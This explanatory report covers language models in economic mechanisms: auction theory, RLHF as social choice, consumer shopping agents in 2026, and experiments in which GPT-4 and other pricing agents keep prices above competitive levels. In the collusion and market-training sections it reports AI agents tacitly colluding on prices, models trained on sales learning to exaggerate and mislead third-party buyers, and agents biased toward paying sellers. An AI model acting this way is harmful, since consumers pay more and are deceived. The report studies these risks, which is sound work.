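# Language models and economic mechanisms: how models act in markets, and how incentives act on models

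## What economic mechanisms are and how language models meet them

An economic mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an outcome and payments. Auctions are the standard example, but an online shop that ranks its sellers by customers' stars also runs one. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write text one small piece at a time. People and companies now let these models shop, bargain and set prices, and the companies that build the models train them partly on what users prefer. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), learning AI systems began in 2023 both to take part in mechanisms and to design them.

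### Mechanisms and truthful bids

Whoever designs a mechanism has to work without facts that the participants keep to themselves. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a bidder who hopes for a low price has a reason to understate it. In the standard model, which Novikov sets out, each participant holds some private information and sends a message, and the rules map all the messages to an outcome. A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In symbols:

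uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is what participant i truly knows, such as the value of the painting to that person, and θᵢ′ is any false report. θ₋ᵢ is the reports of everyone else. F is the rule that determines the outcome, including payments, and uᵢ measures how well participant i does. The inequality must hold for every participant, every true value, every false report and every combination of reports from the others.

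The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, meets this standard. Bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values the painting at 10 and Ben values it at 8. If both bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while Ben pays nothing and gains nothing. The table shows what happens when one of them changes their bid and the other stays truthful.

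| Bidder | Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (value 10) | 12 | wins, pays 8 | 2 |
| Ann | 10, truthful | wins, pays 8 | 2 |
| Ann | 7 | loses | 0 |
| Ben (value 8) | 5 | loses | 0 |
| Ben | 8, truthful | loses | 0 |
| Ben | 11 | wins, pays 10 | −2 |

Neither can do better than a truthful bid, whatever the numbers. A bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, because the highest rival bid, p, sets the price. Suppose the painting is worth v to the bidder. If v is above p, a truthful bid wins and the bidder gains v − p. If v is below p, a truthful bid loses, which is better than paying more than the painting is worth to them. A false bid either leaves the result unchanged or makes it worse.

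Under the more familiar rule, where winners pay their own bids, Ann would gain nothing by bidding 10. Her best bid would be a little above 8, so she and Ben would each have to guess the other's bid, which they don't need to do under second-price rules.

They do so only for a bidder who acts alone and an auctioneer who follows the rules. If Ben agrees to bid 1, Ann's price falls from 8 to 1, and she has 7 extra to share with him. An auctioneer who has read Ann's bid could invent a rival bid of 9.90 and charge her that. According to Novikov's survey, the designer's credibility has become a research topic of its own. Novikov also points out that the classical definitions of protection against coalitions do not cover learning algorithms that drift toward high prices without communicating.

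### Price competition between two sellers

In most markets, sellers post prices without an auctioneer. Suppose two companies sell similar but not identical coffee machines. If one raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more on every machine it still sells, but it loses some customers. A few of them decide not to buy a machine, and the rest go to the rival. How far the company can profitably raise its price depends on what the rival charges.

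Economists judge the resulting prices against two reference points. The first is the Nash price. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own choice, so at the Nash prices neither coffee-machine company can earn more by changing its price while the other's stays the same. This is a weaker property than strategyproofness, because each price only has to be the best reply to the price the rival actually charges. The Nash price depends on how similar the products are. If customers saw no difference between the machines and always bought the cheaper one, the companies would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to cost.

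The second reference point is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both companies would charge to maximize their joint profit. It is higher than the Nash price because a joint owner loses less from raising the price at one machine than a separate seller would, since customers who switch to the other machine are still buying from the same owner.

Both companies would therefore earn more at the monopoly price than at the Nash price, but in a single round neither could trust the other to stay there, because each would gain by cutting its price slightly and taking the other's customers. A price above the single-round Nash price is called supracompetitive. Such prices can last when sellers compete repeatedly, because a seller that undercuts the other may face a price war later. Experiments with pricing software use a formal version of this game to measure where the observed price falls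 between the Nash and monopoly prices.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The kettle costs thirty", for example, it might give "dollars" 70% and "euros" 15%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 such steps. Each step uses computing power, so providers usually bill by the token.

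The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, the model's parameters, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, whether a spam message or a doctor's letter, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

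Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or rewards. In one form, the developer collects examples, such as good replies to customers, and trains the model to make those replies more probable. Another form, reinforcement learning (RL), makes actions followed by high reward more likely. The developer has the model attempt a task several times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters to favour those that scored well. RL doesn't require anyone to write good answers in advance, but someone must decide what earns a high score, such as a passed software test, a completed sale or a five-star rating.

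In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices between answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

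If the two numbers are equal, the formula predicts an even split; if A's is higher by 1, it predicts that about 73% will choose A. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high r.

A rater in this process is in much the same position as a bidder, because many people report preferences and a rule combines their reports to determine how the model behaves. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of research that treats RLHF as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The formula shows one difficulty. If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, the reward model gives short answers an advantage of about 0.4, and training that pushes hard for reward will produce short answers for everybody. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that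 models often reflect only the majority's preferences when developers ignore such disagreement.

### From model to agent

An LLM agent is a language model that takes actions for a person or firm, such as buying a kettle. A model on its own only produces text, so a developer connects it to other software and runs it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, for example a search query or a click on a button. A program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next instruction. The loop ends when the task is done or the agent hands it back.

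OpenAI's Dots, a line of personal agents, have this structure. They launched on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and each gets its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). They can browse the web, send email or make purchases through the accounts and services the user has given them access to (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

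An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, though mechanism design often uses the same word for whoever sets the rules, as Novikov does. Economists have long studied what happens when an agent's interests differ from its principal's, as when an estate agent earns more from a quick sale than from a good one. A shopping agent adds a third party, the company that built it. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, traces the idea of software as a personal assistant to a 1994 article by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, and warns that such an assistant, if it works, will stand between its users and everything they buy. Whoever trains and runs it may then have their own interests in what it picks.

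### Influence in both directions

Language models and economic mechanisms affect each other in two ways. The first is that models act in markets. For example, a shopper asks her agent for a kettle under 40 dollars, and the agent reads a dozen product pages, chooses one and pays. If many shoppers do this, sellers have reason to set prices and write product pages to suit how agents choose rather than how shoppers do. Some of those sellers may also use models to set their prices.

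Incentives also act on models. Suppose a company asks customers to rate each conversation with its customer-service model and trains the model on the ratings. If customers give five stars for a refund and two for a correct explanation of why none is due, the model will learn to promise refunds, even if nobody wanted it to.

Sun and colleagues also describe a two-way relation, but between language models and game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Researchers use games to test and train models, and the models in turn change the situations that the theory describes. Novikov distinguishes three lines of work since 2023, which together cover both directions. One studies language models as participants in markets, for instance as pricing agents. Another applies social choice theory and contract theory to the training of AI systems. The third designs auctions in which the outcome is a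 generated text and bidders pay to influence its wording.

### Consumer agents at the end of 2026

Until recently, shopping agents were mostly hypothetical. Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that acts on its own initiative to help people meet their goals. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over 200 dollars. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) adds that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. By November 30, downloads had passed 20 million,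 according to Faisal's *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (2026), though not everyone who downloads an app uses it. OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers paying 100 dollars a month, then extended them on December 2 to the 20-dollar plan and to users in Europe.

The best count of actual purchases is *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention to online merchants. It covers Black Friday to Cyber Monday and includes only orders that an agent placed itself. Such orders ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season on Forter's network. Muse accounted for 53% of them in the last week of November, xAI's Grok for 19% and ChatGPT for 18%. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. Four in five agent orders went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would, up from 15% in early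 September, before Muse reached the network.

A multiple of 197 mostly reflects how little agents bought in 2025. Their share of all orders still appears to be well under 1%, though estimates disagree. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. That is hard to reconcile with Forter's figures, because if agents' orders are more than twice the usual size, their share of value should be larger than their share of transactions. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%.

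Many more people use AI to choose products than to pay for them. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used it to choose, according to Manic's figures. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites through links from AI services rose 91% from the year before and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. The second figure does not prove that the AI persuaded people, because those who arrive from an AI service may already have decided to buy. Lack of trust is one obstacle to letting AI handle the payment too. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Another obstacle is that agents often shop poorly. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a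 hair appliance, only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Sellers still gain when an AI recommends their products, even if shoppers make the payment themselves.

The companies behind these agents also face incentives. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, Osmonbekov reports, while keeping basic use free for consumers. Meta would then earn a fee if Muse completed a purchase but not if it advised the user to wait, although Osmonbekov doesn't report any effect on Muse's recommendations. To reduce computing costs, OpenAI began in November to route Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. One of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measure, and Forlini links the cheaper subscription to these savings.

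## Four views of what markets and language models will do to each other

Agents placed well under 1% of orders around Black Friday 2026, so predictions about their effect on markets still rest mostly on theory and experiments. There are four main views, and hardly anyone holds only one. Optimists expect agents to make markets work better, because searching, comparing and bargaining will take little effort. Critics of delegation expect buyers to lose through high prices, biased advice and agents of unequal strength. Critics of market training worry that models will learn whatever sells. Designers think the outcome depends on the rules, and that good rules can make self-interested participants behave well.

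### Agents will make markets work better

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a business could, in principle, buy everything it needs on the market, even an hour of typing. He answered that using a market involves transaction costs on top of the price. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists these as the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. A firm employs a typist because finding and bargaining with a new one every morning would cost more.

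Transaction costs also prevent trades. Suppose a buyer values a service at v and a seller can provide it at a cost of c. A trade would make the two better off by v − c between them, but it is worth the trouble only if

v − c > t

where t is what they spend on finding each other and reaching a deal. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, give the example of a consumer who hesitates to change her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances all over again. If a new preparer would save her 80 dollars, but switching takes five hours that she values at 20 dollars each, she is right to stay. Her old preparer can charge up to 100 dollars more than the competition without losing her. If an agent could pass on her records for 2 dollars, she would switch, or the old preparer would have to lower the price.

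The optimists' central claim is that t consists largely of human labour, which AI can replace. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mention one exception in *The Coasean Singularity?*, the slides of a talk on the same work. Some people enjoy running an errand, as the novelist Kurt Vonnegut did in an essay on buying envelopes. But few enjoy comparing the prices of gas grills, and Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents even when the decisions are slightly worse, if the agents save enough effort. Agents would also take on tasks that nobody would otherwise attempt.

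The first large effects should come where the stakes are high, there are many options and one side has far more experience. A family may buy a home once in a decade, while the broker on the other side sells homes all year. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give the family the knowledge of a frequent trader. Ben Manning, who co-wrote the chapter, suggests that people could use an agent instead of a broker to find and secure an apartment, according to MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*.

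Sellers would then have to compete differently. Some phone companies profit from customers who misjudge how much they will call and choose the wrong contract. An agent that knows a customer's past usage could choose the right one, and Shahidi and colleagues expect it to ignore advertising that carries no information. As more demand went to products that suit people, producers would learn what customers want and have more reason to make it. Agents could also bargain more patiently than people do. An agent could start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep many negotiations open at once.

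Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research expect the largest change to be in the position of platforms such as Amazon and Expedia. These companies set a standard way for buyers and sellers to deal with each other and charge a fee for it. If a consumer's agent can talk to any company's agent in ordinary language, buyers and sellers need the standard less. Platforms could still sell insurance or settle disputes, but customers could leave them more easily. Attention would also become less scarce, since an agent can consult far more sellers than a person can. Reliable feedback from people who have used a product would become the scarce resource, and companies would compete for it with better prices and service. The researchers call this a "preference economy". They also expect new products, such as a news article that leaves out what the reader already knows, sold for a payment too small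 to be worth making by hand.

Agents don't have to be perfect to have these effects. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the Coasean chapter, Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal when they should compare them with the people they would replace, who often don't know exactly what they want either. By that standard, Visa's shopping test, in which many agents failed to find a suitable product, would need a group of human shoppers for comparison.

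The optimists also have doubts. Many economists predicted that the internet would make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same product, but this largely didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues add that easier search can raise prices when products differ. A plausible reason is that a customer who has found exactly the right product is less tempted by a cheaper one. Agents could also cause congestion. If every job seeker can send a tailored letter to a thousand employers, each employer has more letters to read and learns less from each. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave the net effect on welfare open.

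### Buyers will lose by delegating

Lower search costs help buyers less if sellers' agents also stop competing on price. Before language models, researchers had shown in simulations that simple learning programs can learn to charge prices above the competitive level without being told to. Sceptics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that neither objection applies to language models, because developers have already trained them and they can cope with many different situations.

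A shop owner can tell a language model to maximize long-run profit. The model may then keep the price high to avoid starting a price war, as models did in the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues. If a competitor's model does the same, customers pay more, even though the owners made no agreement and may not have wanted this result. Regulators would have trouble preventing this because the instructions contain nothing forbidden, and even the model's developer cannot fully explain why it chose a price.

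Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat collusion as one of a wider class of problems that arise only when several agents interact. Making each agent faithful to its principal does not solve these problems. For example, two pricing agents that keep prices high serve their principals well, but customers pay more. Better models may not prevent collusion either. Better communication should help agents that share a goal to coordinate, but it may also help agents with a reason to collude.

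Hammond and colleagues also doubt that advances in AI will by themselves make bargaining efficient. Suppose a seller would accept any price for an old bicycle and knows only that the buyer values it at either 40 or 100 dollars, with equal probability. Asking for 40 guarantees a sale, but asking for just under 100 and refusing to go lower brings in almost 50 on average, because half of all buyers accept. The seller therefore does better with the higher price, and half the time a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen. More talk doesn't help, because a buyer who values the bicycle at 100 gains by claiming to value it at 40. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under broad conditions, no rules for voluntary bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile trade when each side keeps its valuation private. Some trades would therefore fail even if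 t in the optimists' formula fell to zero.

Agents will also differ in strength. Hammond and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the gap between people with strong agents and those with weak ones or none. Today most people have access to much the same online services. But some newer models give better answers when they use more computing power, so a person who pays more for each negotiation might get a better deal each time. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, which is mainly about designing better markets, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to negotiate at very high frequency, much as trading programs now trade shares. A small advantage would then be repeated over many negotiations. Whether every buyer will have the knowledge of a frequent trader, as the optimists hope, therefore depends on who can afford which agent.

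Several of the arguments about biased advice come from the optimists themselves. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring along from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends them much as a bowling alley rents out shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and may have better data, but it can favour products that earn the platform more, or never look at other sites. Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse completes a sale gives it an incentive to bias advice in this way. Rothschild adds that platforms can deliberately keep communication costs high by refusing to let outside agents connect. Buyers would then have capable agents that could only deal with approved sellers. Rothschild and colleagues call this an "agentic walled garden" and concede that it has advantages, such as protection against fraud, but warn that a few companies could use it to extract large profits.

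### Competition will corrupt the models

In these arguments, models that companies use in markets harm buyers. El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that markets will also change the models. Suppose a company has a model write two sales pitches for the same phone case, sees which one customers prefer and trains the model on the winner. If slightly exaggerated pitches win slightly more often, training makes the model more likely to exaggerate. This happens even if nobody asks for it, and a manager who looks only at sales will see an improvement. The same applies when a campaign trains a model on votes or an influencer trains one on clicks.

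Companies have strong reasons to train models this way and weaker reasons to prevent the damage. The public bears most of the cost of deceptive advertising, El and Zou argue, and the company may have to answer for it only if a court finds it liable. Economists call this a market failure. To put it in symbols, let x be the amount of exaggeration, s(x) the profit it brings the seller and h(x) the harm it does to others. A seller who looks only at profit keeps exaggerating until a little more no longer pays:

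s′(x) = 0

If the seller also counted the harm, it would stop earlier, at the point where the next bit of exaggeration does as much harm as it adds to profit:

s′(x) = h′(x)

A company that voluntarily stops there may lose customers to one that doesn't, so El and Zou expect a race to the bottom. Their title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which an ancient god of human sacrifice stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

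This can also happen without training. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers and users select among finished models. A company that tries five models as sales agents and keeps the one that sells most may end up with the least honest of them. Hammond and colleagues expect the danger to be greater when success depends on doing better than others, because one agent's loss is then another's gain.

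In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to markets where some agents write product listings and others read them. A seller's agent can do exactly what its vendor asks and still mislead buyers it never communicates with. Tests of honesty miss such cases because they mostly examine what a model tells the person it is talking to. Tang and colleagues conclude that honesty toward third parties is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Their argument combines the two critical views, since the model becomes less honest and this harms buyers.

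Much of this case depends on whether exaggeration increases sales. Optimists such as Shahidi and colleagues hope that buyers' agents will check every claim and ignore those that fail. Exaggeration would then not increase sales, and training on sales would not reward it. But Shahidi and colleagues also note that companies have begun to write content specifically to influence language models, a practice called generative engine optimization. This could teach sellers' models which claims buyers' agents fail to check.

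### Good rules can make self-interest useful

Bidders in a second-price auction bid truthfully even if they care only about themselves. Designers conclude from such cases that people and agents respond to rules, and that someone can choose the rules. El and Zou accept part of this argument, and end by calling for incentives that make companies bear the social costs of the models they deploy. If a seller had to pay for the harm h(x), it would maximize s(x) − h(x) and stop exaggerating at the right point, even if it cared nothing for the public. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charges of this kind in 1920, but setting them requires someone to measure the harm, which is difficult.

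Some charges are easier to set. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit, so whoever sends an agent pays for the load it causes. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites may have to charge for each post to keep agents from flooding them.

They also see agents as a way to use mechanisms that have been too demanding for people. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. In a job market, every applicant first applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. An employer may drop someone it has kept if a better applicant arrives. When there are no more rejections, the provisional matches become final. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer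 each other to their final matches. The mechanism is also strategyproof for the applicants. But it needs long rankings, and hardly anyone can rank a thousand jobs. An agent might produce the ranking from a short description and its user's past choices.

Tomašev and colleagues want to design whole markets for agents. If no one plans these markets, they expect an economy of agents to emerge anyway, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Trouble in one could then spread quickly to the other. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money.

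Such a currency could also make bargaining fairer. Suppose two agents want the same holiday apartment for the same week. The agent whose user cares less can give way in return for some of the currency and spend it later on something that matters more to that user. Tomašev and colleagues propose to give every user the same amount to start with, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and to let agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The outcome should pass what Dworkin called the envy test. For any two users i and j,

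uᵢ(Bᵢ, mᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Bⱼ, mⱼ)

where Bᵢ is what user i's agent has bought, mᵢ is the currency it has left, and uᵢ measures how much user i values the two together. In words, nobody would rather have what someone else ended up with. If everyone starts with the same amount and faces the same prices, this follows directly, because i's agent could have bought whatever j's agent bought.

Tomašev and colleagues would rely more on reputation. When one agent answers a user with the help of a second, which in turn used a third, they want credit to pass back along the chain according to what each agent contributed. Agents that did useful work could charge more, and an agent that cheated would lose more in future business than it gained.

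*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) is narrower and more mathematical. It covers how advertisers could pay to influence model-written text, such as a single advertisement for both an airline and a resort. Ordinary auction theory assumes that bidders can put a value on every possible outcome. A language model gives only next-token probabilities, from which one cannot tell how much worse another text would be for the advertiser. Dütting and colleagues therefore look for rules that give good incentives under very weak assumptions about what bidders want, and their token auction has a counterpart to the second-price payment. They also observe that developers who use RLHF take the honesty of raters for granted. Designers could also look for rules that reward honest rating, and for contracts under which a provider gains nothing by billing for unnecessary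 tokens.

Rules need someone to set and enforce them, but the designers, Tomašev and colleagues, concede that no single actor controls how closely the agent economy connects to the human one. Changing that connection requires many parties to act together. They also concede that equal budgets may not produce equal results, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say. Three of Tomašev's coauthors, Joel Leibo, Matija Franklin and Iason Gabriel, also contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, which proposes remedies too, including identifiers for agents and public subsidies for access to AI. Designers and critics therefore disagree less about the dangers than about whether rules can contain them.

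### The questions of fact that divide them

The four views make different predictions on nine questions.

1. Do pricing agents collude, or do they only charge high prices? If agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts, the critics of delegation are right to expect more capable models to make things worse, and designers need rules that make punishment harder. If the high prices are mistakes, competition may correct them, as optimists would hope. The critics of market training gain only if training on profit strengthens the habit.

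2. Do agents that can write to each other fix prices, and is that illegal? Optimists want agents to communicate freely, so they lose most if agents use the same channel to form cartels. If existing law covers such agreements, designers have a tool ready. If it does not, the critics of delegation have a stronger case. Agents that refused to join a cartel, even at a cost in profit, would count against both groups of critics.

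3. Do language models bid and rank options as economic theory expects? Designers need agents that recognize when truthful bidding is best, and optimists need agents whose rankings reflect what their users want. If choices depend instead on irrelevant details, such as the order of a list, sellers can exploit this. That would support the critics of delegation, and the critics of market training too if sellers' models learned the trick from their sales.

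4. Who gains when agents bargain for people? Optimists would be right if agents reached more deals and both sides shared the benefit. If the stronger agent mostly takes money from the weaker one's user, the critics of delegation gain, and designers have to equalize the agents as well as the budgets. The critics of market training would want to know whether the winning agents bluff and lie.

5. Can sellers mislead the agents that buy? A no would help the optimists and remove much of the reward for dishonesty on which the critics of market training base their case. A yes would strengthen both groups of critics. Designers would then have to add checks on sellers' claims, or penalties for false ones.

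6. Can influence over a model's answer be sold without spoiling the answer? This tests the designers most directly. Success would also help the optimists, because advertising could pay for free agents that still served their users. Failure would support the critics of delegation, who expect a free agent to favour whoever pays for it, and would give the critics of market training another example of revenue making answers worse.

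7. Does training on market success make models less honest? The critics of market training have the most at stake. If the effect is large and survives instructions to be truthful, the optimists cannot rely on competition to improve sellers' conduct, and buyers have more to fear from delegation. If simple safeguards remove it, designers can treat it as an ordinary engineering problem.

8. Can the people and companies that rate models be kept from gaming the ratings? Optimists expect an economy built on reliable feedback, and designers want reputation to discipline agents, so both need a yes. With a no, buyers could not tell good agents from bad ones, as the critics of delegation fear, and developers would train models on false signals.

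9. Does payment by the token reward providers for overcharging? If it does, agents lower transaction costs by less than optimists assume, and the critics of delegation can add the agent's own provider to the list of those who profit at the buyer's expense. Designers would gain if another payment rule removed the temptation at a reasonable cost. For the critics of market training, it matters whether providers also train models to write more than the task needs.

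## Do pricing agents collude, or do they only charge high prices?

Two pricing agents that charge high prices may each be avoiding a price war, or they may have misjudged the market. Most researchers study the difference using the same game, which economists used to study simpler pricing programs before anyone tested language models in it.

### The pricing game

The game is a repeated, formal version of the earlier example of two companies that sell similar coffee machines. In each period both set a price at the same time, customers choose, and each seller learns its own sales and profit and usually the rival's price. A run lasts for a hundred periods or more. Out of every 100 potential customers, seller 1 gets

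q₁ = 100 · e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Economists call this formula logit demand. The prices are p₁ and p₂, a is the quality of the products, and a₀ is the appeal of buying neither. μ measures how different the products seem to customers. If μ is very small, nearly everyone buys the cheaper one.

In the usual setting a is 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The Nash price is then about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The last row of the table shows what seller 1 can earn by undercutting the monopoly price. When seller 1 undercuts, its most profitable price for a single period is 1.66.

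| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both 1.47 (Nash) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| both 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| seller 1 at 1.66, seller 2 at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Researchers usually report results as a price index:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. An average price of 1.70 gives an index of 0.5. When the index is above 1, the sellers charge more than a monopolist would, which reduces their profit.

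### What makes a high price collusive

In the table, seller 1 gains 7.4 in one period by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66. Suppose seller 2 responds by charging the Nash price from then on. Seller 1 will then earn 22.3 instead of 33.8 in every later period. Whether the cut still pays depends on δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Both sellers do best to keep their prices up if

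δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

where D is the profit in the period of the cut, C the profit while both prices are high, and N the profit at the Nash price. With the numbers in the table, δ must be at least 0.39. If seller 2 would not react at all, the cut would pay at any δ. The threat of punishment is therefore what holds the high price in place, and Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count only prices with such a threat behind them as collusion.

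Prices can also stay high without a threat of punishment. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested UCB, a simple learning program that uses only its own past profits and favours prices that might still turn out well. Two competing copies stayed close to the highest price allowed, although neither could detect or punish a price cut by the other.

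Not everyone thinks the distinction matters. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices harm consumers whatever produces them, and that authorities judge executives by what they do because they cannot see into their minds either. That is a good argument about harm already done, but it doesn't address whether the price will last. Any seller can profit from cutting its price if nobody would react, but if rivals would punish the cut, the price can stay high for as long as the same sellers compete. The remedies differ too, since a seller that has misread its market needs better information, while the remedy for a cartel may be to give its members less information about each other's prices.

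### Q-learning, the forerunner

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists showed that simple programs can learn to punish without instructions to do so. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the last period, so with 15 possible prices the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

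Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

In this formula, s is the situation, p is the chosen price, π is the profit it brought, and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the value of the best price p′ in the new situation. α, usually 0.15, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program starts by choosing prices at random and shifts over millions of periods to those with the highest values.

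Two of these programs ended up charging prices above the competitive level, and they responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several periods. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, the rival lowered its price by 1.3 times the original cut, and the seller that cut first lost money. The rival also lowered its price after the other seller raised its price, so these programs may react to any unusual price, whether or not it takes customers from them.

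### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the same game

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4 in late 2023 and have extended the study several times, most recently in August 2026. In each of 300 periods, each agent receives its cost, a price ceiling, data on the last 100 periods and its notes from the previous period. The agents cannot exchange messages. They are instructed to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run".

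The researchers added one of two sentences to the prompt. One tells the agent to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The other states that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither refers to cooperation or price wars. In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents with the profitability version charged clearly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their joint profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked whether a lower price sells more, these agents said yes 20 times out of 20, so they had the information given in the other version.

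When the two versions competed with each other, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the agent with the undercutting sentence earned more. In a well-enforced cartel, the cheaper seller would not have this advantage. Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer early profit to late profit. In theory, this should weaken the threat of punishment and lower prices, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often.

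To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war. The agent then set its price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both kinds of sentence replaced all of the agent's notes but moved prices in opposite directions, so the content of the sentence must have mattered. The test shows that concern about price wars raises prices, but not whether the rival would start one.

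Fish and colleagues looked at how agents' prices moved together. When its rival had charged 0.10 more in the previous period, an agent charged 0.010 more with the profitability version of the prompt and 0.002 more with the undercutting version. They interpret this as agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. However, even a seller that cares only about today's profit charges more when its rival does. Tran and Yu told OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to ignore future profits and found a link twice as strong as GPT-4's.

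Fish and colleagues obtained similar results in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Two agents that each valued an item at v bid for it 300 times. In a single auction, competition should drive both bids up to v and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 0.115v, while those told that higher bids win more often made 0.006v.

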